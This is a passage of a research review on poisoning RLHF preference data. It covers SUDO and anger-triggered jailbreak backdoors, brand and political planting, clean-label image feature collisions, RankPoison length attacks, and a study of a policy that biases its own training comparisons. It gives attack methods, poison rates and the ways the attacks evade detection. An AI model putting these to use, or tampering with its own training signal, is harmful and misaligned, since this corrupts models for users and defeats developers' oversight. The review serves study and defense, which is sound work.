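They also tried choosing the poisoned comparisons more carefully. One attacker used only the comparisons with the greatest difference in harmfulness, as measured by a clean reward model. Another used only conversations about a single topic, murder. Accuracy on triggered prompts was as follows for the 7B model:

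| Poison rate | Random choice | Most harmful | Murder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, careful selection did worse than random choice. At 3 percent it looked much better, but the 13B model reached 29.5 percent at that rate with random choice, so the 38.2 percent may partly reflect an unlucky training run. By 5 percent, the three methods were indistinguishable.

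The choice of which comparisons to poison seems to matter less here than in the attack studied by Wu and colleagues, who found that choosing the right labels to flip can greatly reduce the number of flips needed. Their attacker could not add anything to the data, and so needed flips that pushed in the same direction. Here every poisoned comparison contains "SUDO", so even randomly chosen ones share something that the honest ones lack.

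The murder-only result also shows that the reward model learned from one topic to reverse its judgment on others, because the test covered all kinds of harmful requests.

### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies with PPO against the poisoned 7B reward models. They took 224 prompts from the test set and generated an answer to each with and without "SUDO". They removed the trigger before a clean reward model scored the answers, so that only differences between the answers could affect the scores.

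In the two baselines, PPO with a clean reward model made the answers substantially safer than SFT alone, and adding "SUDO" to the prompts of an unpoisoned policy had no effect.

When the reward model was poisoned, the backdoor appeared in both the 7B and 13B policies only when the poison rate reached 5 percent, and it was stronger at 10 percent. At 4 percent, the reward model already preferred the harmful answer in about 70 percent of triggered comparisons, yet the policy still gave safe answers. The reward model's accuracy on triggered comparisons changed by only about two points between poison rates of 4 and 5 percent, so it is a poor guide to whether the backdoor will reach the policy.

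The poison rate affects the policy in two ways because the developer reuses the prompts in PPO. Raising the rate from 4 to 5 percent makes the reward model's reversal more consistent and increases the number of triggered prompts in PPO from about 1,700 to 2,100. Rando and Tramèr suggest that both changes help the attack, the second by giving PPO more chances to reinforce harmful answers that earn a high reward.

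They tried to separate the two by running PPO for two passes over the data at a poison rate of 3 percent. The backdoor now appeared, but it was weaker than after one pass at 5 percent, even though the policy was trained on more triggered prompts in total (about 2,550). The number of exposures therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the second pass repeated prompts from the first.

A poisoning rate of 3 percent was also enough when the poison was concentrated on murder. The resulting policy gave harmful answers to triggered prompts about murder, but this behavior generalized only partly to other topics, much less readily than it had in the reward model. This is probably because all the triggered prompts in PPO were about murder, so the policy had no chance to try harmful answers on other topics.

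Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference at 3 percent. Rando and Tramèr had tried it because they suspected that a policy rewarded only for harmlessness might learn to refuse everything, which might hide the backdoor.

The scores of answers to ordinary prompts stayed about the same as the poison rate increased. These scores measure harmlessness, so they don't show that the answers remained useful. Rando and Tramèr report that some of their models produced badly formatted or useless text. They reduced the problem by adding bad outputs to the reward model's training data as rejected answers, and by adjusting the KL penalty and the length of training.

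### Why supervised training alone did not produce the backdoor

Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models with SFT alone on the datasets with 5 and 10 percent poison, the two that had worked with PPO. The trigger did not produce harmful answers to unseen prompts and topics, even though SFT trains the policy to imitate the harmful answers directly.

They conclude that RLHF makes the backdoor universal, and they suggest that this is because PPO can generalize. The comparison supports the first claim better than the second, because the SFT-only models lacked both PPO and a reward model. The reward model had already learned to reverse its scores on prompts outside its training data, so PPO may have needed only to follow those scores. In either case, the full procedure blocked the effect of small amounts of poisoned data and spread the effect of larger amounts further than SFT did.

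The experiment doesn't show how many answers became harmful, because its results are scores instead of attack success rates. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, give a better idea of the effect's size, though at a much higher poison rate. For a contest in finding hidden triggers, they trained five 7B policies by the same method, each with a different trigger and a poison rate of 25 percent "to ensure strong backdoors". On a clean reward model's scale, the policies' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.2 without the trigger and from −5.2 to −12.0 with it.

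The triggers were therefore highly effective in all five policies, though not equally. Each policy had its own trigger, so the choice of trigger may have mattered more than it did in the reward-model tests, or training may have gone differently. The backdoors were also not perfectly specific to their triggers. Random strings lowered one policy's average score from 2.8 to −0.5 but had almost no effect on another's. One contestant recovered the exact trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" by looking for words whose internal representations differed most between the five policies, but a developer would rarely have such a set of models to compare.

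### What the attack depends on

Poisoning 5 percent of this dataset means corrupting about 2,100 comparisons, which Rando and Tramèr think might be impractical for a real attacker. If there were as few annotators as in Wu and colleagues' example, four people could supply that 5 percent.

The result also depends on three choices in the experimental design:

- The developer reuses the annotator's prompts for PPO.
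- Nobody checks the labels for signs of an attack. Filtering out harmful prompts would not be a substitute, because the dataset is supposed to contain harmful prompts so that the model can learn to refuse them.
- The SFT data also contains the poisoned answers. Rando and Tramèr say that they included them for simplicity and that the attack works with clean SFT data too, but they give no figures for that case.

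The first two choices help the attacker, and the third may too. But the attack may also have been weaker than it could be, because the answers came from an existing dataset instead of from the models under attack. The simulated attacker therefore could not look for prompts on which those models were especially vulnerable. The 5 percent figure is the dose this attack needed in this setup, not a general safety threshold.

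### Triggers that sound like ordinary speech

The trigger "SUDO" is conspicuous. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that appending it to prompts raised their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, by 59 percent. The researchers' own triggers, which are angry sentences, raised it by 2.7 percent. Their backdoor is meant to respond to any violent request that comes with an expression of anger, including wordings that never appeared in training.

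An angry user could set off this backdoor without having heard of the attack, whereas a secret word is useful mainly to people who know it. For the same reason, a safety tester is more likely to find this backdoor by accident.

Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 4,700 angry sentences for training and 560 for testing. To select triggers, they converted the training sentences into vectors, reduced these to their 10 main directions of variation, grouped similar sentences, and kept the one nearest the center of each group. They added the selected sentences to violent prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and swapped the labels. At a poison rate of 1 percent they used 100 different sentences, about four times each, and at 10 percent they used 2,000, about twice each. Variety helped the backdoor respond to new wordings, but too many different sentences weakened the link between anger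 and the harmful answer.

Most of their experiments use DPO, which has no separate reward model to corrupt. In one test with PPO, they trained reward models on the poisoned comparisons, then used those reward models to train two small policies, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4.1 judged whether the policies' answers to 200 violent prompts were harmful. The table gives the percentage judged harmful for policies poisoned with "SUDO" and for those poisoned with angry sentences.

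| Policy and poison rate | "SUDO" policy, with "SUDO" | "SUDO" policy, with new angry sentences | Anger policy, with training sentences | Anger policy, with new angry sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 1% | 62.5 | 42.0 | 60.0 | 57.3 |
| Gemma-2B, 10% | 70.1 | 46.3 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 62.3 | 43.7 | 63.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 70.3 | 49.4 | 74.5 | 75.4 |

The anger backdoor worked about as well with new sentences as with those from training, which is good evidence that the policies had learned something broader than a list of phrases.

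The absolute percentages are harder to interpret. The "SUDO" policies had no angry triggers in their training, yet they gave harmful answers to 42 to 49 percent of the angry requests. Either these small models were not very safe to begin with, or the "SUDO" poison made them less safe in general. We can't tell which, because the comparison didn't include an unpoisoned policy. The angry triggers raised the rate of harmful answers by 15 to 26 percentage points relative to the "SUDO" policies.

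Dutta and colleagues also report an "unintended harm rate" of 22 to 25 percent for these policies, measured on 200 prompts that should not activate the backdoor. Only 50 of these prompts are violent requests without a trigger. The other 150 are ordinary helpful requests, some with an angry sentence attached. A policy with a 22 percent rate gave 44 harmful answers, so it could have failed on anywhere from none to 88 percent of the untriggered violent requests. The combined rate therefore can't be used to establish that the policies were safe on violent requests without the trigger.

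These problems make it risky to read the 1 percent results as refuting the 5 percent threshold that Rando and Tramèr found. Dutta and colleagues also concentrated all their poisoned data on violent requests, much like the murder-only attack that succeeded at 3 percent. They also tuned the training settings in trials with the "SUDO" attack, which a real developer would have no reason to do.

PPO was slightly more resistant than DPO. With new angry sentences and a poison rate of 10 percent, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers 75.4 percent of the time after PPO and 81.2 percent after DPO. At a poison rate of 1 percent, the figures were 65.5 and 68.8 percent, respectively.

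Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defenses on a DPO-trained Llama-3.2-1B, and none removed the backdoor. Without a defense, the backdoor's success rate with new angry sentences was 75.8 percent. Five of the defenses left it above 70 percent. The sixth, which merges the model's weights with those of other models, lowered it to 53.2 percent.

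## Can a reward model be made to favor a brand or an opinion?

The attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues is meant to make a language model mention a chosen name in its answers, with praise or criticism as the attacker prefers, no matter what the user asked. It has no trigger because a trigger would hide the planted behavior until someone used it, and an advertiser or propagandist gains more from planted praise when more people read it.

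The experiments covered six targets: Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. Combining each target with two sentiments and two datasets (Stanford Human Preferences and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF) gives 24 attacks.

### Three kinds of planted comparison

The researchers used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to write the planted answers. They gave it a prompt and the answer people had preferred, then asked for a similar answer from someone with a positive or negative view of the target. They discarded drafts that left out the target's name or were more than 1.5 times as long as the original.

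Suppose the attacker sells earplugs and wants praise for them in answers to the dog question. Planted answers can enter the dataset in three kinds of comparison:

- Planted praise beats the answer people rejected. The earplug recommendation wins against the sedative, which teaches the reward model that naming the brand is good.
- Planted praise beats planted criticism. Both answers name the earplugs, so the name can't explain the label and the reward model has to attend to the sentiment.
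- The answer people rejected beats planted criticism. Even the sedative wins against a complaint about the earplugs, which teaches the reward model that silence about the brand is better than criticism.

An ablation shows why the attack needs the last two kinds. On HH-RLHF, reward models trained on only the first kind ranked the planted answer above the one people had preferred 99.6 percent of the time, but they did the same for answers with the wrong sentiment 99.4 percent of the time. They had learned to reward the name almost regardless of what the answer said about it. With all three kinds, answers with the wrong sentiment beat the preferred answer only 21 percent of the time, while answers with the right sentiment still beat it 88 percent of the time.

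Halving the amount of poisoned data only slightly reduced the reward model's preference for the name, to 86 percent, but answers with the wrong sentiment again won 79 percent of the time. So training a reward model to favor a brand takes fewer poisoned comparisons than training it to favor only praise of the brand.

### How far the scores moved

The main attack added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to HH-RLHF, a poison rate of 4.6 percent, and 3,500 to Stanford Human Preferences, a rate of 1 percent. At least half of the poisoned comparisons in each dataset were of the first kind. The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters.

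The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which the reward model ranked the planted answer above the one people had originally preferred, averaged over the six targets.

| Dataset and sentiment | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, praise | 30.5 | 95.2 |
| HH-RLHF, criticism | 13.9 | 80.4 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, praise | 62.1 | 91.2 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, criticism | 67.4 | 88.5 |

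Poisoning did not change accuracy on clean data. The reward models' training data did not include this comparison, because the attack paired planted answers only with rejected answers or with each other.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested whether the poisoned reward models had learned to favor the brand itself or other features of the planted answers. They swapped each name in the test answers for a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or BP for Shell. The preference for the planted answer fell from 88 to 64 percent on HH-RLHF and from 90 to 75 percent on Stanford Human Preferences. They rightly take the drop as evidence that the name matters. But 64 percent is still far above 22 percent, the rate at which clean HH-RLHF models preferred the unswapped answers, so much of the boost seems to go to competitors' names too, or to the way PaLM 2 inserts a name into a text.

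Length can't be the main explanation. The planted answers in HH-RLHF were longer than the preferred ones about three-quarters of the time, but the planted criticism was longer too, and the poisoned reward models usually ranked it below the shorter original.

### From the scores to the answers

The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters. It was first trained with SFT on the preferred answers, including the planted ones, which made up 2.3 percent of the SFT examples for HH-RLHF and 5.1 percent for Stanford Human Preferences. It then went through three rounds of best-of-N, using the poisoned reward model's scores to select from 32 sampled answers per prompt. Because both the SFT data and the reward model were poisoned, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the reward model.

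This table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned the target in the intended sentiment after the third round.

| Target | HH-RLHF, praise | HH-RLHF, criticism | Stanford, praise | Stanford, criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 100.0 | 55.7 | 99.7 | 38.9 |
| Coca-Cola | 99.9 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Pfizer | 99.9 | 0.6 | 99.5 | 18.4 |
| Planned Parenthood | 99.5 | 75.2 | 96.3 | 1.2 |
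| Refugees | 99.7 | 1.9 | 33.9 | 16.4 |
| Shell | 99.9 | 52.2 | 93.4 | 3.0 |

Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the rate rose over the rounds and ended at 10 percent or more. By that standard, 18 of the 24 succeeded. In ten of the twelve praise attacks, the target appeared in at least 95 percent of answers. In one of those ten, 95.2 percent of the Stanford answers mentioned Shell, but only 93.4 percent praised it. The rate could rise very fast. On HH-RLHF, 8 percent of answers praised Coca-Cola after SFT, and 56, 97 and 99.9 percent did after the first, second and third rounds.

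Testers would quickly notice a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in every answer, including answers about wrinkles and bedbugs. The researchers call this over-aggressive and suggest that an attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts, which they leave to future work. An attack that put the brand in only 11 or 16 percent of answers might do more harm in practice because it would be harder to detect.

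Criticism was harder to plant, for at least two reasons on HH-RLHF. The clean reward model ranked planted criticism above the preferred answer only 14 percent of the time, so the poisoned data had to change its rankings more. The policy also produced less criticism to reinforce. After SFT, it criticized the target in at most 2.4 percent of answers, whereas it praised the target in between 3.1 and 13.9 percent. The criticism figures are also less exact, because PaLM 2 judged the sentiment of the answers, and in a manual check it was right about only 80 percent of those from the HH-RLHF criticism attacks.

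### Two thresholds, and what they leave out

Looking over the 24 attacks, Baumgärtner and colleagues found two cutoffs. Attacks failed when the reward model preferred the planted answer to the originally preferred one less than 82.8 percent of the time. And every attack succeeded in which more than 5.3 percent of the policy's answers after SFT already mentioned the target in the right sentiment. (With 32 draws, a rate of 5.3 percent is enough for the reward model to find such an answer on most prompts.)

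The one exception to the reward-model cutoff is the HH-RLHF attack to plant criticism of Coca-Cola. The reward model's preference was only 71.4 percent, but the policy reached 11.2 percent, just above the threshold for success.

A strong reward-model preference is close to necessary for an attack to succeed, but it isn't sufficient, since 3 of the 20 attacks at or above 82.8 percent failed. Of the 12 attacks that started at or below 5.3 percent, 6 succeeded, so a high starting rate, though sufficient here, wasn't necessary.

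Even together they don't settle every case:

| Attack | Reward-model preference | After SFT | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for refugees, HH-RLHF | 95.4 | 3.1 | 99.7 |
| Praise for Coca-Cola, Stanford | 94.0 | 3.2 | 6.1 |

The two attacks started from nearly identical conditions, yet one came to dominate the model's answers and the other had almost no effect. One possible reason, which nobody has checked, is that the reward model was evaluated on answers by PaLM 2 but ranked the policy's own answers during training. If the policy's mentions of Coca-Cola were clumsier than PaLM 2's, that evaluation would overstate how often the policy's mentions won. The cutoffs come from the same 24 attacks they describe, all with one policy and one training method, so they are better read as a summary of those attacks than as safety limits for other systems.

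### What a clean reward model would have picked

Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated what would happen if an attacker could poison the SFT data but not the reward model. They had a clean reward model rank the answers that the poisoned policies had written at each stage. After SFT and after the first round, the clean model rarely picked an answer that named the target, even though such answers were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. It began to pick them only once most of the candidates named the target.

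This is evidence that the corrupted reward model, and not just the SFT poison, caused the growth. A simple defense may be to take the SFT data and the reward model's comparisons from different sources, so that one injection can't reach both.

The test was only a simulation, because the researchers did not train a policy on the clean model's picks. The later candidates came from policies that the poisoned reward model had already shaped, so a clean training loop might never have produced candidates that mostly named the target. The researchers also did not test a poisoned reward model with clean SFT data. They infer that this attack would work only if the clean policy already mentioned the target in more than about 5.3 percent of its answers, as it might with a very common name.

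### Planting a preference with honest labels

Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that their planted answers are hard to detect because they closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning. This is true for an automatic filter, but a person would catch some of them at once. When a user asks for a major battle of the American Civil War, for example, one planted answer is the Pfizer vaccine. The clean HH-RLHF reward models, a rough stand-in for an annotator, ranked planted praise above the rejected answer 63 percent of the time and planted criticism only 53 percent of the time, so fresh annotators would probably overturn many of the attacker's labels.

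*BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on image generators that this kind of check does not detect. The attacker submits pairs of images and lets honest annotators choose one from each pair. This is called clean-label poisoning because every label is the one a careful person would give.

The attack exploits a difference between what people see and what the reward model sees. Many image reward models pass the image through a public encoder such as CLIP, which turns it into a list of numbers, and train only a small network on top. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same numbers. For a prompt that contains a phrase such as "traffic accident", the attacker makes three images:

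- a target image that shows the planted content, such as blood
- a good image without blood that fits the prompt
- a worse image, also without blood

The attacker then alters the good image so that the encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as the target image. If g is the encoder, the problem is

minimize ‖g(x) − g(x_target)‖² subject to ‖x − x_good‖∞ ≤ 8/255

No color value in any pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, so the altered image looks like the good one. The attacker makes many small adjustments and after each one brings the image back within the limit. The result is called a feature collision. Annotators compare the altered image with the worse one and pick the altered one because it is better. The reward model is trained on the same label but extracts features of blood from the altered image, so it learns to score blood highly when the prompt mentions a traffic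 accident.

In a blind test with 120 pairs and three annotators per pair, the altered image won 91.7 percent of the time, and the annotators flagged under 1 percent of the altered images as suspicious. Duan and colleagues call this direct but limited evidence because the study was small.

The attacks are triggered by phrases that ordinary users type in their prompts. In the revised version of the paper, Duan and colleagues tested six attacks on a dataset of 44,900 comparisons, at a poison rate of 2 percent. Two types of reward model came to prefer images with the planted content in 88 to 100 percent of test pairs. A clean CLIP-based reward model preferred the bloody picture of an accident 26 percent of the time, while the poisoned model preferred it 98 percent of the time.

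They then trained two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with GRPO against the poisoned reward models. The table gives the percentage of images in which a majority of three AI judges found the planted content.

| Phrase and planted content | SDXL, clean | SDXL, poisoned | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident", blood | 3.1 | 60.9 | 4.7 | 92.6 |
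| "attractive lady", black skin | 2.3 | 52.4 | 1.6 | 67.6 |
| "CEO", bald | 4.8 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 64.8 |
| "fruit", strawberry | 9.4 | 85.9 | 6.3 | 89.8 |
| "cat", anime style | 3.9 | 53.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| "old", eyeglasses | 26.6 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 87.5 |

The one failure looks much like the failed Coca-Cola attack. The poisoned reward models preferred anime cats about 90 percent of the time, but the clean Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced none in 256 attempts. Duan and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that GRPO failed because it had almost no such images to reward. DPO, which doesn't need the generator to produce them by chance, raised the rate of anime cats to 15.6 percent.

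Standard checks didn't help much. Six statistical detectors, set to wrongly flag 1 percent of clean comparisons, each caught fewer than 7 percent of the poisoned ones. An image safety filter removed most of the blood but let through the other five kinds of content, such as strawberries, because they aren't unsafe. The generators worked as well as before on ordinary prompts.

The attacker needs a copy of the encoder, which is easy to get if the developer uses a public one. Text has no exact equivalent of a change too small to see, because a careful reader can notice even one replaced word.

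### When the biased answer really is better

An attacker who works with text can also get honest labels by making the answers with the planted content the best ones. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies a policy that does this to its own training data. If the policy supplies both answers in a comparison, and writes well when it promotes Nike and badly when it doesn't, annotators who care only about quality will keep choosing the promotion.

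The researchers built such policies by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of good answers with the planted content and poor answers without it. Their most detailed tests planted the word "AI", which is easy to count. GPT-4.1 ranked the policy's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 percent of the comparisons only the chosen answer contained the word, and in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. A survey of human annotators found a similar imbalance, 36 percent to 1.3 percent.

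The word's wins outnumbered its losses by 343 to 1, so the log-odds rule for a single feature predicts a weight of nearly 6. But the trained reward model's average scores differed by only 0.6 between matched answers that were nearly identical except for the word. The chosen answers in the training data were also better written, so the reward model may have learned to favor them largely for their writing. It still scored the answer with the word higher in 77 percent of matched pairs, and PPO raised the share of the policy's answers containing the word from 19 percent to 100 percent.

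Best-of-N sampling favored Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike in the same way, along with sexist, populist and militarist claims. The main policies showed this effect mostly when the prompt contained "can you", but a version without a trigger showed it too. In that version, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 45 percent with one sample to 97 percent with the best of 16.

The clean reward model that blocked planted brands in the earlier simulation does not protect here. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models that, on matched pairs, scored answers with the word "AI" slightly lower. Best-of-N with these models still made the word more frequent. The models were scoring correctly because the answers with the word were better, so selecting for quality also selected for the word. When the researchers removed the link between quality and the word, the increase disappeared.

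The biased reward model had a smaller effect on its own. With PPO, it raised the frequency of "AI" from 10 to 21 percent in an ordinary policy built on Qwen3-4B, and from 11 to 15 percent in one built on Llama-3.2-3B. In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues mixed biased comparisons into HH-RLHF at rates of 0, 3 and 5 percent, and the amplification emerged at 5 percent. They produced all of these policies through deliberate training and leave open whether a link this strong ever arises by accident.

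### Political slant

Opinions are harder to count than brand names. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attempt to make models express a negative stance toward AI whenever the subject came up, by poisoning 10 percent of the comparisons. The models were trained with DPO, and the planted preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. One explanation the paper offers is that DPO rewards a gap between two answers and doesn't directly make the planted one likely. The criticism attacks on HH-RLHF also had trouble getting a policy to say something it had seldom said before.

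A slanted reward can move a model's politics if the model's candidate answers include slanted ones. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward as a weighted sum of 89 separately scored behaviors, two of which were arguing for liberal and for conservative positions. They raised one of these two weights, lowered the other by the same amount, and used the new reward to pick the best of several answers to each prompt. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers shifted three open models in the intended direction, even on political topics absent from the training data. Two of them, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, could reach or pass both ends of the political range the researchers found among existing models.

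Here the researchers set the weights openly, as someone publishing a reward model might, rather than slipping comparisons into its training data. In another experiment, closer to poisoning, they altered the labels on job recommendations so that the answer matching a gender stereotype won more often. Conventional reward models learned the bias and passed it to the policy, which then also gave more stereotyped movie recommendations. The weighted-sum reward passed on very little of the bias. It had a score for treating men and women differently but none for which of them should get which job, so it had almost no way to learn the stereotype from the false labels.

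That protection probably wouldn't extend to a political attack on the same reward model. Liberal and conservative argument each have their own score, and Gaebler and colleagues let the comparisons make the weight on either score positive or negative, even in a version that fixed the sign of every other weight. Slanted comparisons could therefore shift these two weights, though a developer who looked at the list of weights might notice.

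## Can flipped labels make a model write longer answers?

An annotator who can only choose between two existing answers can mislabel comparisons so that the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. *RLHFPoison* describes an attack called RankPoison that does this. It is possible because the answers already differ in length, whereas the annotator has no way to add a brand name to either of them.

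Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so longer answers cost users more and use more of the provider's computing power. The researchers also chose length because it is separate from safety. A tester would probably notice if the safety training had been undone, so they wanted to know whether an attacker could plant a new behavior while leaving that training intact.

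### Choosing which labels to flip

RankPoison chooses the labels in three steps:

1. Find the comparisons in which the longer answer lost. Flipping any of these gives length an extra win.
2. Among them, keep those that a clean reward model scores most nearly equal, up to 25 percent of the training set.
3. From that pool, flip the comparisons with the largest differences in length, up to 5 percent of the training set.

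The second step protects safety accuracy. It ranks comparisons by how much a flip would change the clean reward model's loss, which turns out to be the size of the score difference d:

|−log σ(d) + log σ(−d)| = |d|

If the clean reward model scores two answers 3 points apart, flipping their label raises the loss from 0.05 to 3.05. If the difference is 0.2, a flip only raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.80. Many pairs with the larger gap contain a refusal and a dangerous answer, and flipping their labels would teach the reward model to prefer the dangerous one. An ideal pair to flip would be two equally harmless refusals, one of 40 tokens and one of 120.

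Flipping the labels on closely matched pairs doesn't necessarily weaken the attack, because the gradient shift from a flip doesn't depend on the reward model's confidence. In a linear reward model, the best pairs for this attacker to flip differ a lot in length but little in safety.

The attacker needs a clean reward model and access to the whole dataset, which a single annotator normally doesn't have. The clean reward model seems easy to replace. The attack lengthened answers slightly more than before when it used BeaverDam-7B, a public moderation model, for the second step.

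### How much longer the answers became

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 clean instruction examples, so the poison could reach the policy only through the reward model. They trained the reward model on the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of about 330,000 comparisons, and ran PPO on prompts from the same collection. As a baseline, they flipped 5 percent of the labels at random among the comparisons from the first step. These flips all favor the longer answer, so they are not noise.

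| | Clean | Random flips | RankPoison | RankPoison without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer answer | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| Reward model's safety accuracy | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Policy's mean answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 | 116.1 |
| Answers longer than the clean policy's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% | 82.4% |
| Answers judged harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |

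RankPoison made the average answer 36 percent longer. When asked how to make a bomb at home, the clean policy refused in 46 tokens. The poisoned policy refused in 127, mostly by repeating that bombs are illegal and dangerous.

The poisoned reward model produced a wordier policy even though it showed no overall preference for length, choosing the longer answer in 50.2 percent of test comparisons. One likely reason is that the safer answer in this dataset is often the shorter one, because refusals are short, so the comparisons mix a preference for length with a preference for safety. A well-behaved policy mostly faces a choice between two safe answers, and the reward model may well favor the longer of those. The researchers didn't measure comparisons between safe answers separately.

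The attack reduced harmlessness more than the paper suggests. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 percent, although a clean reward model gave the poisoned policy's answers a slightly higher average score. GPT-4 judged 48 percent of the poisoned policy's answers to be both longer than the clean policy's and just as harmless, compared with 32 percent after random flips. On helpfulness, GPT-4 also preferred the poisoned policy somewhat more often than the clean one, but it was instructed to consider the level of detail, which favors longer answers.

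The effect was similar with LLaMA-13B. On the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, RankPoison raised the average answer length from 42 to 55 tokens, while random flips had no effect. RankPoison barely worked on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, where answers grew from 55 to 61 tokens. Ordinary RLHF hadn't worked well on that model either, leaving 41 percent of its answers harmful.

### An ordinary word as a trigger

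An attacker who can only flip labels can't add "SUDO" to a prompt, but can use a word that is already there. The researchers flipped labels only for questions beginning with "How". They narrowed the pool in the second step to 10 percent because fewer than a quarter of the prompts began this way.

| | Clean, "How" | Clean, other prompts | Poisoned, "How" | Poisoned, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
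| Reward model prefers the longer answer | 32.9% | 43.6% | 64.8% | 44.3% |
| Reward model's safety accuracy | 71.0% | 69.7% | 60.2% | 70.1% |
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 65.3 | 62.3 | 80.8 | 71.1 |
| Answers judged harmful | 1.9% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 14.3% |

Answers to "How" questions grew by about 16 tokens, as intended, but answers to other prompts also grew by about 9. The increase on other prompts probably arose during PPO, because the reward model's preference on those prompts had hardly changed. A policy that learns to write more when a question starts with "How" may also write more in general.

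The reward model's safety accuracy fell by 11 points on "How" questions, yet the policy's answers to them stayed almost as safe as before. On other prompts, the reward model was as accurate as before, but harmful answers became much more common. The clean policy almost never gave harmful answers to "How" questions, so PPO may have had few to reinforce. That doesn't explain the increase on other prompts. It could be variation between training runs, since the results have no error margins, but random flips caused an even larger increase, to 19.6 percent.

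### Poison rates, training time and exclamation marks

At a poison rate of 1 percent, both kinds of flipping made answers longer than the clean policy's on fewer than half of the prompts. RankPoison needed a rate of at least 3 percent to reach half. Its effect peaked at 5 percent and then declined, because its second step limits the pairs that can be flipped to a quarter of the data. An attacker who flips 20 percent has to use most of those pairs, including ones whose answers hardly differ in length.

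Increasing PPO training from one pass over the prompts to three made answers longer and less often harmful, so the attack became stronger and harder to notice. The effect of training the reward model for longer was less simple. The reward model trained for one pass had the strongest preference for longer answers, but the policy trained against it wrote the shortest answers of the three policies compared.

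The researchers then flipped 5 percent of the labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks. The rate of exclamation marks in the policy's answers rose from 1.7 to 76.3 percent. This change is much larger than the 36 percent increase in length, probably because exclamation marks are rare in safety answers and so easier to corrupt.

### Why filtering by loss backfired

The researchers also tried a loss-outlier defense, like the one Wu and colleagues tested, and set it to remove 5 percent of the comparisons. Average length fell from 85.6 to 76.8 tokens, still well above the clean policy's 63.1. Harmful answers rose from 9.9 to 12.0 percent, even though the reward model's safety accuracy returned to its clean level.

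RankPoison's second step is nearly a method for evading this filter. It avoids comparisons where a false label would produce a high loss, so much of what the filter removes is likely to be unpoisoned comparisons that are difficult for the reward model. Some of those teach it about unusual kinds of harm.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing comparisons according to how much damage a flip *could* do. Their score for a comparison is

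s = β‖ψ(x, y1) − ψ(x, y2)‖

where ψ lists an answer's features. Swapping the label doesn't change s, so an attacker can't disguise a comparison by flipping it. One version of the method drops the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the most flips the developer expects, and another gives them less weight. Both lose honest data too. The guarantees apply to DPO with a linear scoring rule, and hard removal helps most when the flips are concentrated on high-scoring pairs. RankPoison does look for large differences, but only in length. Two refusals of very different lengths might be close together in most other features, and then the method would keep them.

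### Length bias without an attacker

Shifting length takes more flips than shifting a rare feature, but length is a convenient target in other ways. The attacker doesn't have to write anything, and nearly every comparison is a candidate for flipping. The policy can also always write a slightly longer answer, so PPO has something to reinforce from the start, whereas one image generator never drew anime cats, so there were none to reinforce.

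A planted length bias can also pass for an ordinary one, because many uncorrupted reward models favor longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public datasets in which people, upvotes or an automatic procedure had preferred the longer answer only 56 to 63 percent of the time. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.55 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The reward models had low confidence on most of their training comparisons. When they had high confidence, they mostly favored the longer answer, even when that prediction was wrong. A slight preference for longer answers in the labels can dominate the scores when everything else is hard to learn.

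PPO then exploited it. In the setting based on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens, a much bigger increase than RankPoison caused. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained. They also ran PPO with a reward that measured nothing but length, and simulated annotators liked the results about as much as those of ordinary PPO. (These annotators were language models, which may have a length bias of their own.)

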